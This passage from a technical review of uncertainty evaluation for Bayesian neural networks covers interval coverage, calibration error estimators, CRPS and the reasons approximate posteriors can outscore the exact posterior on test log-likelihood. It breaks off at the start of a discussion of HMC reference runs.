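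The difference can be large even in the simplest model. Harris and Breheny take one unknown number $\theta$ with a standard Gaussian prior and a single observation $y$ of it, with noise of standard deviation 1. The posterior is Gaussian with mean $y/2$ and variance $1/2$, so the exact 80% interval is $y/2 \pm 0.91$. Its coverage depends on the true value:

| True $\theta$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
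| Coverage of the exact 80% interval | 93% | 79% | 43% | 12% |

The coverage averaged over the prior is exactly 80%, because values near zero are common under the prior and values near 3 are rare. The interval has the same width for every $y$, so it does not widen when the prior is badly wrong. *There Is No Free Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) illustrates this by simulating a 20-coefficient regression whose posterior has a closed form. As the prior moves away from the data, correct coverage requires wider intervals, but the ordinary Bayesian intervals keep the same width.

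A real dataset comes from one function, not from repeated draws from the prior, so coverage for that function is what matters in practice. Statisticians have studied this for models simpler than neural networks, using credible sets, regions that hold a stated share of the posterior probability. Szabó, van der Vaart and van Zanten (2015), in *Frequentist coverage of adaptive nonparametric Bayesian credible sets*, summarise earlier results for a signal observed in noise. Exact credible sets typically cover well if the prior favours rougher functions than the true one, but they can be far too small, with coverage of zero, if it favours smoother functions.

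Estimating the smoothness from the data is a natural remedy, but Szabó and colleagues prove that the credible sets still fail to contain some functions. These functions look smooth at the scales that the data can resolve but are rougher at finer scales, so the chosen prior is too smooth and the credible set is too narrow.

Even in favourable cases, the coverage of a credible interval may not converge to its stated level. *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression* (2017) studies the case of a single input spread evenly over an interval, with a prior rougher than the true function. As the amount of data grows, the coverage of a 95% credible interval tends to 97.6% or 96.9%, depending on the smoothness of the prior. *Uncertainty Quantification for nonparametric regression using Empirical Bayesian neural networks* (2022) describes current understanding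 of such coverage for deep networks as very limited.

A wrong prior, a wrong likelihood and a poor approximation can all cause miscoverage, and coverage alone is not enough to tell which is responsible. In their second regression task, Yao and colleagues used data from one fixed curve and described the model as well matched to it, but HMC's 95% intervals had a PICP of only 0.86. An approximation that widened those intervals could have come closer to 95% coverage by moving away from the posterior.

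### Expected calibration error

In classification, calibration plays the part that coverage plays in regression. Take a model that assigns probability $Z = f(X)$ to the outcome $Y = 1$. It is calibrated if, for example, 70% of the cases to which it assigns a probability of 0.7 turn out positive, and likewise for every other value. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] - Z\,\big|\Big].$$

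With more than two classes, papers commonly apply this to the most probable class only, comparing its stated probability with the model's accuracy.

The inner expectation causes trouble, because exact forecast values such as 0.7134 rarely occur twice in a test set. The usual solution is to sort forecasts into bins. If bin $\ell$ contains $n_\ell$ of the $n$ test points, with mean forecast $\bar Z_\ell$ and share of positives $\bar Y_\ell$, then the estimate, in the form that *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives, is

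$$\widehat{\mathrm{ECE}} = \sum_{\ell} \frac{n_\ell}{n}\,\big|\bar Y_\ell - \bar Z_\ell\big|.$$

Binning can make the estimated calibration error too low, because opposite errors in the same bin cancel. Suppose half the forecasts in a bin are 0.62 and their outcomes are positive 72% of the time, while the other half are 0.68 and their outcomes are positive 58% of the time. Every forecast is wrong by 0.10, but the mean forecast and the share of positives are both 0.65, so the bin adds nothing to the estimated error.

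Sampling noise makes the estimated expected calibration error (ECE) too high. Even for a perfectly calibrated model, the share of positives in each bin will usually differ by chance from the average forecast, and because ECE uses absolute differences, these deviations don't cancel out. With 15 bins and 1,000 test points whose forecasts are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a perfectly calibrated model has an ECE of about 0.04 on average. With 10,000 points, the average is still about 0.012.

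More bins reduce the cancellation but leave fewer points in each, which increases the noise. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) reports that, with a finite sample, the binned estimate can be too high or too low, and that adding bins does not always improve it. In *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, Futami and Fujisawa (2024) derived upper bounds on the bias for bins of equal width and bins with equal numbers of points. They also derived the number of bins that minimises the bias.

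In practice the upward bias often dominates. In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested estimators on a benchmark where they knew the true calibration error. They took the forecasts of 176 real binary classifiers, learned a curve relating each classifier's forecasts to the observed frequencies, and drew new labels from that curve. The median true calibration error was 0.012, no larger than the noise in the example with 10,000 points. Most estimators that fit bins or curves to the same points used to measure the error overestimated it in 69% to 98% of the draws.

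Their alternative is to learn a correction on part of the test data and measure how much it reduces a suitable loss on the rest. A poor correction can only lower this estimate in expectation, so the estimate tends to be slightly low instead, though it was too high in 13% to 34% of draws.

No estimator of calibration error can be reliable for every model and dataset. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) states this precisely for the squared calibration error, $\mathbb{E}\big[(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z] - Z)^2\big]$. If a model's possible forecasts fill an interval around some value $c$, then for every estimator there are data distributions on which its expected value is wrong by $c(1-c)/2$ or an amount arbitrarily close to it. This bound is 0.125 for $c = 0.5$, and it does not shrink as the sample grows.

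To see why, suppose all the forecasts are very close to 0.5. The labels might be fair coin tosses, which would make the forecasts almost perfectly calibrated. Or each exact forecast value might always come with the same label, with the zeros and ones arranged in an intricate pattern, which would make the squared calibration error about 0.25. If no forecast value repeats in the sample, we can't tell these cases apart, so any estimate of the error must be off by at least about 0.125 in one of them.

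So intricate a pattern is unlikely in practice, and one can do much better by assuming that the error changes gradually with the forecast. Chatterjee and Barber sort the test points by forecast and multiply the errors of neighbours:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{rankECE}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\big(Y_{(i)} - Z_{(i)}\big)\big(Y_{(i+1)} - Z_{(i+1)}\big).$$

Chance deviations in neighbouring labels are independent, so their products average to zero, but a bias that neighbours share does not average out. The estimate needs no bins, and its expected value never exceeds the squared calibration error. The shortfall is at most $(V+1)/n$, where $V$ is the total amount by which the error rises and falls as the forecast goes from 0 to 1.

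### Calibration error and refinement error

Even a perfect measurement of calibration would cover only part of what makes a probability forecast good. Let $C = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f(X)]$ be the true class frequencies among cases with the same forecast. Given the forecast, the labels follow $C$, so the expected log loss is the entropy of $C$ plus the KL divergence from $C$ to the forecast. Averaging over forecasts gives

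$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log f_Y(X)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(C \,\|\, f(X))\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[H(C)\big]}_{\text{refinement error}},$$

where $f_Y(X)$ is the probability that the forecast gave to the class that occurred and $H$ is entropy. Every proper loss has a decomposition of this kind. Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Early Stopping*, show that the refinement error equals the smallest loss that anyone could reach by relabelling the forecasts:

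$$\text{refinement error} = \min_g\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss of } g(f(X))\big].$$

Refinement error is the loss that remains after ideal recalibration, which replaces each forecast with the actual class frequencies among cases given that forecast. It is low if the forecasts separate the classes well, even if the stated probabilities are wrong. Calibration error and refinement error generally reach their minima at different points in training.

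A forecaster can get a perfect calibration score by ignoring the inputs. Suppose 30% of patients have a disease, and a model always gives a probability of 0.3. Among patients with that forecast, 30% have the disease, so the calibration error is zero. A second model sorts patients into two equal groups, in which 50% and 10% have the disease, but gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.05:

| Model | ECE | Calibration part of log loss | Refinement part | Total log loss |
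|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.611 | 0.611 |
| Two groups | 0.075 | 0.021 | 0.509 | 0.530 |

The second model is worse calibrated but has the lower log loss, because it tells the doctor something about individual patients.

Calibration is therefore weak evidence of posterior fidelity. A base-rate forecast can be well calibrated without using a neural network. Methods such as temperature scaling can also lower the calibration error of almost any approximation after training. Temperature scaling multiplies the log probabilities by one fitted constant and renormalises them, which leaves the distribution over weights unchanged.

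### The continuous ranked probability score

For regression, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) judges the whole forecast, as log-likelihood does, but it also takes account of distance. Let $F(z)$ be the probability that the forecast gives to values up to $z$. The score for an observation $y$ is

$$\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \big(F(z) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le z\}\big)^2\, dz.$$

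A lower CRPS is better, and the score has the same units as the target. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, CRPS equals the absolute error.

In the temperature example from the previous section, two forecasts had equal log scores because both gave a density of 0.01 to the observed 20 degrees. If both are Gaussian, centred on 21 and 40 degrees, their standard deviations must be about 0.32 and 13.65 degrees. Their CRPS values are 0.8 and 13.2 degrees.

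If observations follow a distribution with cumulative probabilities $G(z)$, the indicator in the formula equals 1 with probability $G(z)$, and the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim G}\big[\mathrm{CRPS}(F, y)\big] = \int \big(F(z) - G(z)\big)^2 dz + \int G(z)\big(1 - G(z)\big)\, dz.$$

Only the first integral depends on the forecast, and that integral is zero only if $F = G$, so CRPS is strictly proper. $G$ is the data-generating process, so CRPS, like test log-likelihood, measures how close the forecast is to that process and not to the exact posterior.

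NLL penalizes extreme overconfidence far more heavily than CRPS does. Suppose a Gaussian forecast misses by 1 unit. With a standard deviation of 0.1, its NLL is about 49 and its CRPS is 0.94. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.01 raises the NLL to about 5,000 but the CRPS only to 0.99. One such point can dominate the average NLL of a whole test set, whereas the CRPS of a narrow forecast can't be much larger than the miss.

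### How much do the measurements depend on the training set?

Most comparisons train each method on one or a few training sets, and a different training set could change the scores and the ranking. *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured this variation for six methods: a MAP network, Monte Carlo dropout, SWAG, Bayes by Backprop, deep ensembles and conformal prediction. Conformal prediction sets the width of its intervals from the network's errors on points held back from training. Every network had two hidden layers of 64 units and predicted a mean and a noise variance at each input.

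They used one synthetic regression dataset, with 1,200 points and noise that varies with the input, and four real ones: Energy Efficiency, Concrete Compressive Strength, Kin8nm and Yacht Hydrodynamics. They set aside a fixed 30% of each dataset for testing. They then drew 50 random subsets of the rest at each of up to five sizes, from 30 to 500 points, and trained every method from scratch on each subset.

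To compare the methods, they fitted a Bayesian hierarchical model to the scores. For method $m$ on subset $i$, the score is

$$y_{m,i} \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_m + \gamma_i,\, \sigma_m^2), \qquad \gamma_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_\gamma^2), \qquad \mu_m \sim \mathcal{N}(\mu_0, \tau^2).$$

Here $\mu_m$ is the method's underlying score, $\gamma_i$ allows for subsets that are harder or easier for all methods, and $\sigma_m$ lets some methods vary more than others. The fitted model gives the probability that one method has a lower $\mu_m$ than another, and they counted a probability above 0.95 as strong support. For PICP, they used a similar model for the number of covered test points.

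Coverage varied widely between runs. With 50 training points from the synthetic dataset, the PICP of 90% intervals had a standard deviation of 0.047 for dropout and 0.169 for SWAG. Every run used the same test set, so this variation came from the training subset and the randomness of training, and a larger test set would not remove it.

SWAG's average PICP was 0.893, almost exactly the stated 90%, while dropout's was 0.689. But SWAG's intervals had an average width of 5.8, about nine times dropout's 0.65, and the width varied greatly between subsets. The SWAG figures exclude the 12% of runs that failed to converge.

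On the synthetic data, CRPS varied less than NLL for every method and training size, except for SWAG with 30 or 50 points. With 50 training points, dropout had a standard deviation of 0.015 in CRPS and 0.33 in NLL, and ensembles had 0.017 in CRPS and 0.67 in NLL. The MAP network's predicted variance shrank toward zero during training, and its NLL exceeded a million until Zhan and colleagues set a minimum standard deviation of 0.05. They recommend CRPS as the main score for small datasets.

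However, the two scores have different scales, so a smaller standard deviation does not make CRPS better at telling methods apart. With 50 training points, the gap between dropout and ensembles was 0.014 in CRPS and 1.42 in NLL. These gaps are 0.6 and 1.9 times the combined standard deviation of the two methods, so NLL separated this pair more clearly. The reason to prefer CRPS is that extreme values affect it less.

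The ranking of dropout and ensembles changed with the training size and the dataset. The table gives the probability that dropout has the better underlying CRPS:

| Training points | Synthetic | Energy | Concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
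| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

On the synthetic data, ensembles lead with 30 training points and dropout leads from 50 onwards. On Energy, dropout leads at first, but ensembles have overtaken it at 200 training points. On Concrete, neither method passes the 0.95 threshold at any size, since the value at 500 points is 0.945 before rounding. Zhan and colleagues did not compare the methods with a long HMC run, so the rankings show which method predicts better at each training size, but not which is closer to the exact posterior.

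The mean CRPS values alone show the reversal on the synthetic data, although the paper says they don't. With 30 points, dropout scored 0.240 and ensembles 0.223. With 50 points, dropout scored 0.192 and ensembles 0.206. The hierarchical model adds a measure of how strongly the 50 subsets support each ranking.

Even when one method is almost certainly better on average, a single experiment may not show it. With 50 training points, the probability that dropout is better on average is 1.00 to two decimals, but Zhan and colleagues estimate that a new experiment would find it ahead only 72% of the time. The observed gap was about 0.015, and it would have to be 0.021 to be detectable with 80% probability. They needed at least 200 training points to reach 80%.

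One measure can also improve while another worsens. As the synthetic training set grew from 30 to 500 points, the CRPS of ensembles improved from 0.223 to 0.170, but the PICP of their 90% intervals fell from 0.595 to 0.562. Evidently, the mean forecast became more accurate, and this improved CRPS by more than the overly narrow intervals worsened it.

SWAG's reported NLL on the synthetic data falls to 0.69 with 200 points and then jumps to 2.18 with 500. Zhan and colleagues attribute the jump to an overdispersed posterior, but SWAG's intervals were narrowest with 500 points and covered only 56% of the observations. A copying error seems more likely, because the mean and standard deviation exactly match the entry for 30 points.

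The coverage of conformal prediction on Concrete fell from 0.93 with 30 training points to 0.59 with 500. The method guarantees at least the stated coverage on average if the training and test points are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. With about 300 test points, chance alone cannot explain coverage of 0.59 instead of 0.90. The fixed test set probably differed systematically from the training data. If so, the way the data were split may partly explain why the other methods also had low coverage on Concrete, between 0.11 and 0.59 with 500 training points.

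## Why can a worse approximation score higher than the exact posterior?

An approximate posterior can outscore the exact one because test log-likelihood measures how close its forecast is to the data-generating process, not how close the approximation is to the exact posterior. Deshpande and colleagues also identify a third discrepancy, between the exact posterior's forecast and the data-generating process. It depends only on the model, the prior and the training data, so better inference cannot remove it.

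Subtracting the expected score (elpd) of the exact posterior from that of an approximation $q$ makes the relation precise. The unknown constant cancels, which leaves

$$\mathrm{elpd}(q) - \mathrm{elpd}(\text{exact}) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_*(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x, \mathcal{D})\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_*(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

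If the exact forecast equals the process, the first term on the right is zero. No approximation can then score higher than the exact posterior, and the score ranks approximations by how closely their forecasts match the exact one. Otherwise, the first term is positive and is the most an approximation can gain over the exact posterior. An approximation achieves some of that gain whenever its errors happen to move the forecast towards the process.

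### The Gaussian case

With Gaussian forecasts, the effect comes down to two numbers. Let $v$ be the variance that the forecast states, and let $m$ be the mean squared error of its centre, noise included. The expected score is

$$S(v) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi v) - \frac{m}{2v}, \qquad S'(v) = \frac{m - v}{2v^2}.$$

The derivative is positive while $v$ is below $m$ and negative above it, so the score is highest at $v = m$. The variance of the exact forecast does not appear in the formula. If the exact variance differs from $m$, an approximation with the same centre gains by changing the variance in the direction of $m$:

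| Mean squared error $m$ | Exact variance | Score | Approximate variance | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.0 | −1.04 | 0.3 (too narrow) | −0.73 |
| 1.0 | 0.3 | −1.98 | 1.0 (too wide) | −1.42 |

The score rewards the error in both rows, although the errors go in opposite directions.

An approximation can beat the exact posterior without coming near the best variance. In the first row, every variance between about 0.10 and 1.0 gives a higher score than the exact posterior, so a forecast with almost ten times less variance than the exact posterior would still score higher. If the noise variance in that row is 0.2, a single network that makes the same central predictions with no weight uncertainty has $v = 0.2$ and scores −0.74, which also beats the exact posterior.

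The first row resembles the cubic example, in which the exact forecast widened across a gap in the training data while the true curve stayed near the forecast's centre. It may also help explain a result from larger networks. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) notes that Bayesian neural networks have often predicted better after researchers artificially sharpened the posterior. An exact posterior that is too wide for the data would explain this, but so would a faulty sampler, and the paper lists approximate inference among the possible causes.

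### Widening the posterior of a misspecified regression

To show that an approximation has moved away from the exact posterior, one needs a distance between distributions. Deshpande and colleagues use the 2-Wasserstein distance. Picture the distributions $q$ and $p$ as two piles of earth spread over the space of weights. The distance is the smallest root mean square distance that the earth must travel to turn one pile into the other:

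$$W_2(q, p) = \inf_{\gamma \in \Gamma(q, p)} \left(\int \|w - w'\|^2\, d\gamma(w, w')\right)^{1/2}.$$

Each $\gamma$ is a plan for how much earth to move from $w$ to $w'$. Formally, it is a joint distribution with marginals $q$ and $p$. For two Gaussians in one dimension, the squared distance is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations.

Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues (2019) prove in *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* that if the 2-Wasserstein distance between an approximation and the exact posterior is at most $\varepsilon$, then their mean vectors are at most $\varepsilon$ apart and their standard deviations for each weight differ by at most $\varepsilon$. A small KL divergence does not guarantee that the means and standard deviations are close, as the discussion of test log-likelihood showed.

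Deshpande and colleagues drew 100 training points from a process whose noise grows with the input:

$$x \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1), \qquad y \mid x \sim \mathcal{N}\big(x,\; 1 + \log(1 + e^x)\big).$$

Their model is a straight line with standard Gaussian priors on the slope and intercept and a noise variance fixed at 1. It can represent the true line but not the growing noise. The exact posterior is a Gaussian with a closed form, so each approximation's distance from it can be computed. They fitted a variational approximation, which came very close to the exact posterior, and then multiplied its variance by factors of up to 30.

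As the variance grew, the approximation's Wasserstein distance from the exact posterior increased, and so did its test log-likelihood. The pattern was the same with KL divergence or a comparison of posterior standard deviations.

The 95% interval for the slope is [0.63, 1.07] under the exact posterior and [−0.29, 1.99] under the widened approximation, which scores higher. Both intervals are centred at 0.85 and contain the true slope of 1, but a scientist would draw different conclusions from them. Under the exact posterior, $y$ almost certainly increases with $x$. Under the widened approximation, there is about a 7% probability that $y$ decreases with $x$, and the interval includes zero, so by the usual convention the scientist would report no clear relationship.

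The Gaussian formula explains the higher score. Averaged over inputs, the true noise variance is about 1.8. With 100 observations, there is almost no uncertainty left about the line, so the exact forecast has a variance barely above the assumed noise variance of 1. Raising the forecast variance from 1 to 1.8 would improve the expected score by about 0.11 per point. The model's noise variance is fixed, but an approximation that overstates the uncertainty about the line also widens the forecast.

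That extra width does not match how the noise varies with $x$. If the slope and intercept are uncorrelated and have equal variances, the widened forecast has a variance of about 2.7 at both $x = 2$ and $x = -2$. The true noise variance is 3.1 at $x = 2$ and 1.1 at $x = -2$.

The exact posterior assumes too little noise, so some widening of its interval for the slope is justified. In a sample of 100, an interval that allowed for the true noise would be about 1.4 times as wide as one that assumes a noise variance of 1. But the high-scoring approximation made the interval more than five times as wide. The score rises as the interval widens until the forecasts match the scatter of single observations, which is a poor guide to how precisely 100 observations determine a slope.

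### A correct model with ten observations

The effect can also occur when the model is correctly specified. In another experiment, Deshpande and colleagues generated the data from the model itself, a Bayesian linear regression, and used only ten training observations. They compared the exact posterior with approximations whose variances they had multiplied by factors from four to nine, and the exact posterior did not have the highest test log-likelihood.

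*Gibbs representations of predictively oriented posteriors* (2026), citing a 1975 paper by Aitchison, states the classical result that Bayesian predictions are optimal when the model agrees with the process that generated the data. These predictions are optimal on average over the prior, but a test set comes from one setting of the weights, so a worse approximation can still score higher on it.

The one-number model from the discussion of coverage, with a single observation $y$ of an unknown $\theta$, shows the difference. Its posterior variance of 0.5 and noise variance of 1 give the exact forecast for a new observation a variance of 1.5. For a fixed true $\theta$, averaging over the training observation and the new one gives

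$$m = \underbrace{1}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{4}}_{\text{variance of } y/2} + \underbrace{\tfrac{\theta^2}{4}}_{\text{squared bias}}.$$

Now keep the posterior mean and vary only the posterior variance. The best-scoring value is $m - 1$:

| True $\theta$ | Exact posterior variance | Best-scoring variance | Exact score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | −1.54 | −1.53 |
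| 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | −1.62 | −1.62 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.25 | −1.87 | −1.82 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 2.50 | −2.29 | −2.05 |

The exact variance scores best only at $\theta = \pm 1$. Under the prior, $\theta^2$ averages 1, so $m$ averages 1.5, which is the variance of the exact forecast. The inference is perfect and the likelihood is correct in every row, but a posterior with five times the exact variance scores best when $\theta = 3$.

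The general version follows from the fact that, when the weights come from the prior, a new observation follows the exact predictive distribution given the training set. The expected advantage of the exact posterior is then a KL divergence:

$$\mathbb{E}_{w \sim p(w)}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D} \mid w}\big[\mathrm{elpd}(\text{exact}) - \mathrm{elpd}(q)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D},\,x}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x, \mathcal{D})\,\|\,p_q(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big] \ge 0.$$

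When averaged over many functions drawn from the prior, the score difference therefore measures how closely the approximation's forecast matches the exact posterior's, but a benchmark with one real dataset does not provide that average.

Yao and Gelman (2020), in *Holes in Bayesian Statistics*, use a bet to illustrate the dependence on the prior. An experiment yields an estimate one standard error above zero. With a flat prior, the exact posterior gives an 84% probability that the effect is positive, which would justify odds of about 5 to 1. They argue that someone who regularly offered such bets would lose money, because real effects are often no larger than the standard error. If effects instead follow a Gaussian with mean zero and a standard deviation of one standard error, the probability is 76%, or odds of about 3 to 1. The 84% is calculated correctly, but from a prior that does not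 describe the effects people bet on.

Narrow approximations can score higher than the exact posterior in such simple models too. In the post *How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* (2020), Yuling Yao describes a linear regression with 100 observations, 20 coefficients and the correct likelihood. Automatic differentiation variational inference (ADVI), whose posterior was too narrow here, had a higher test log-likelihood than a carefully checked sample from the exact posterior. This result held on average when both the data and the sampling were repeated many times, so luck in one dataset cannot explain it. Yao suggests that the narrowness implicitly acts as a stronger prior.

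The identity above implies that ADVI could not have scored higher than the exact posterior on average if the coefficients had come from the stated prior. The simulation therefore probably used coefficients that the prior described badly. A reader of the post raised this point about a related example, a logistic regression with a flat prior. A flat prior is not a probability distribution, so no simulation can draw coefficients from it, and the reader asked whether the model was then correct.

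That logistic regression comes from Yuling Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*. They raised the correlation between the inputs from 0 to 0.99, which also made the coefficients more correlated in the posterior. ADVI ignores posterior correlations, so its approximation got worse. Its test log-likelihood still rose, because correlated inputs made the outcomes easier to predict, and was higher than the exact posterior's. They attribute ADVI's advantage to the combination of a narrow approximation and a misspecified model.

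### Would more data remove the problem?

A natural reply is that these failures should disappear with enough data if the model is correct. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem supports it. In its plain form, the posterior for a regular, correct model approaches a Gaussian around the maximum likelihood estimate $\hat w$:

$$p(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \mathcal{N}\Big(\hat w,\; \tfrac{1}{N} I(w_0)^{-1}\Big),$$

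where $w_0$ is the true parameter and $I(w_0)$ is the Fisher information, a matrix that describes how sensitively the model's distribution responds to each change of parameter. As *Hidden Axis of Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the posterior variance shrinks in proportion to $1/N$ and the posterior concentrates on the truth. The exact forecast then converges to the data-generating process, and an approximation has nothing left to gain by departing from it.

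*Theoretical guarantees for neural estimators in parametric statistics* (2025) lists differentiability in quadratic mean, which is a form of smoothness, and a non-singular Fisher information as conditions of the theorem. The Fisher information is non-singular when every small change in the parameters alters the distribution of the data. ReLU networks violate this condition because their weights can be rescaled without changing the function, so the information in that direction is zero. The forecast may still converge, since it depends only on the function, but this theorem does not guarantee it.

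Deshpande and colleagues argue that the exact posterior can be relied on to score highest only if the model is correct and there is enough data. Models are usually misspecified in practice, and their example with ten observations shows that a correct model is not enough by itself. Researchers can't check either condition directly with real data, because they would need to know the process that generated it.

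Even when both requirements hold, very different posteriors can get nearly the same score, because with enough data they make almost the same forecasts. Take the one-number model with $\theta = 1$ and 999 observations, where the exact posterior variance is 0.001. An approximation with three times that variance gives an interval for $\theta$ that is 1.7 times too wide, but its forecast variance is 1.003 instead of 1.001, which lowers the expected score by only about one millionth. Even with a paired comparison, one would need roughly eight million test points for the difference to reach two standard errors.

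McLatchie, Fong and colleagues (2024), in *Predictive performance of power posteriors*, prove a general result of this kind. They study posteriors in which the likelihood carries an exponent $\tau$:

$$p_\tau(w \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(w)\, p(\mathcal{D} \mid w)^\tau.$$

A larger likelihood exponent $\tau$ narrows the posterior, and $\tau = 1$ gives the exact posterior. If these posteriors concentrate around a single parameter value as the data accumulate, their forecasts all approach the forecast from the best single estimate, even if the model is wrong. This convergence is uniform over any fixed range of positive exponents. In simulations of a Gaussian mean with exponents from 0.01 to 100, predictive accuracy barely changed over a wide range of exponents, even with moderate sample sizes. The exponent can still matter a good deal in small samples.

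For regular models, test log-likelihood can mislead when data are scarce and loses its ability to distinguish between posteriors when data are plentiful. McLatchie and colleagues say that Bayesian neural networks never meet the assumptions of their proof, so the score may retain more of this ability for large networks, though it would still distinguish posteriors by their predictive accuracy.

If the model is misspecified, more data may not bring the exact forecast any closer to the process. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, explain why by comparing two objectives. The exact posterior is the distribution $q$ that minimises

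$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \int \log p(y_n \mid x_n, w)\, q(w)\, dw + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big).$$

The data enter through an average of logarithms, which favours weight settings that individually predict well. As $N$ grows, the KL term loses influence and the posterior usually collapses onto the best single setting. Their alternative, the predictively oriented posterior, puts the average inside the logarithm:

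$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \int p(y_n \mid x_n, w)\, q(w)\, dw + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p(w)\big).$$

This objective rewards a good averaged forecast, as test log-likelihood does. They prove, under regularity conditions and for large samples, that the alternative predicts strictly better than the exact posterior whenever some average of the settings' forecasts is better than the forecast from any single setting. This advantage does not shrink to zero as the data accumulate. When the model is correct, the difference is small and vanishes with more data.

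In one of their examples, a linear regression coefficient is 2 for a random half of the observations and −2 for the rest, but the model assumes one value for all of them. The best single value is 0, and with enough data the exact posterior concentrates near it, although no observation has that coefficient. A distribution with half its mass at 2 and half at −2 reproduces the data-generating process exactly and gets the highest possible score. It is a very poor approximation to the exact posterior because it puts no probability near 0.

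This is a good reason to prefer the alternative distribution for forecasting, and that distribution may also help to repair the model. *Predictive variational inference for flexible regression models* (2026) describes fitting the approximation for prediction and then comparing its spread with the ordinary posterior's. A marked difference in a parameter's spread suggests that the parameter varies between observations, as the coefficient does in the example. The comparison requires an accurate ordinary posterior, so it would fail if people mistook the higher-scoring distribution for the exact posterior.

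### Coverage and RMSE have the same problem

Interval coverage can favour the same errors. For a Gaussian forecast whose errors are themselves Gaussian with mean zero, the coverage of a 95% interval is

$$2\,\Phi\big(1.96\sqrt{v/m}\big) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. In the case where $m = 1$, the exact variance of 0.3 gives coverage of 72%, while the approximation with variance 1.0 gives exactly 95%. In the case where $m = 0.25$, the exact intervals cover 99.99% of observations and the too narrow ones 96.8%. Coverage prefers the worse approximation both times, just as the log score did.

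RMSE gives a tie in both cases, however wrong the width, because each approximation has the same centre as the exact forecast.

When two forecasts have different centres, the one closer to the exact forecast does not always have the lower error. In the one-number model with $\theta = 3$, the exact forecast is centred at $y/2$ and has an RMSE of $\sqrt{3.5} \approx 1.87$. An approximation that ignored the prior and was centred at $y$ would have an RMSE of $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The prior pulls the exact forecast towards zero, which increases its error at this value of $\theta$.

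Yao and colleagues compare inference methods for neural networks and draw the same conclusion about RMSE and coverage. They argue for separating the choice of a model from the assessment of inference. Adding more predictive measures does not separate the two, because an approximation that corrects for a poor prior or a wrong noise level can improve the log score, coverage and RMSE together. Agreement among these measures is therefore not independent confirmation that the approximation is close to the posterior.

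## What do comparisons with long Monte Carlo runs show?

Predictive scores cannot establish how close an approximation is to the exact posterior, so some researchers compare approximations with a long run of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC). The main comparisons date from 2019 to 2022 and range from networks with 50 hidden units to a modern image classifier. The approximation most similar to HMC had the worst test log-likelihood in one experiment and the best in another. Work from 2025 and 2026 has reduced the computation that sampling requires, but it also gives reasons for caution about using a long HMC run as the reference.

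### How a long run becomes a reference

Write $L(w) = \log p(\mathcal{D} \mid w) + \log p(w)$ for the log posterior without its unknown constant. Each iteration of HMC starts from the current weights $w$ and draws a random momentum $r$ from a standard Gaussian. It then simulates the particle's motion by repeating a small "leapfrog" move with step size $\epsilon$:

$$r \leftarrow r + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla L(w), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \epsilon\, r, \qquad r \leftarrow r + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla L(w).$$

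If the simulation ends at weights $w'$ with momentum $r'$, HMC accepts the new weights with probability

$$\min\Big\{1,\; \exp\big[L(w') - \tfrac12\|r'\|^2 - L(w) + \tfrac12\|r\|^2\big]\Big\},$$

and otherwise records the old weights again. The unknown constant would appear in both $L(w')$ and $L(w)$, so it cancels. A perfect simulation would keep $L(w) - \frac12\|r\|^2$ constant, and HMC would accept every proposal. Smaller steps come closer to this, but each step needs a gradient over the whole training set.

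The simulated path also has to be long enough for each sample to differ substantially from the last. Izmailov and colleagues recommend a length of $\pi\alpha/2$, where $\alpha$ is the standard deviation of the prior. If the posterior were a Gaussian with standard deviation $\alpha$, a path of this length would make successive samples independent. With a prior variance of 0.2 and a step size of $10^{-5}$, producing one sample takes 70,248 leapfrog steps.

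As *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* puts it, HMC is a principled reference given enough samples and a well-tuned simulation. Three studies met these conditions to very different degrees:

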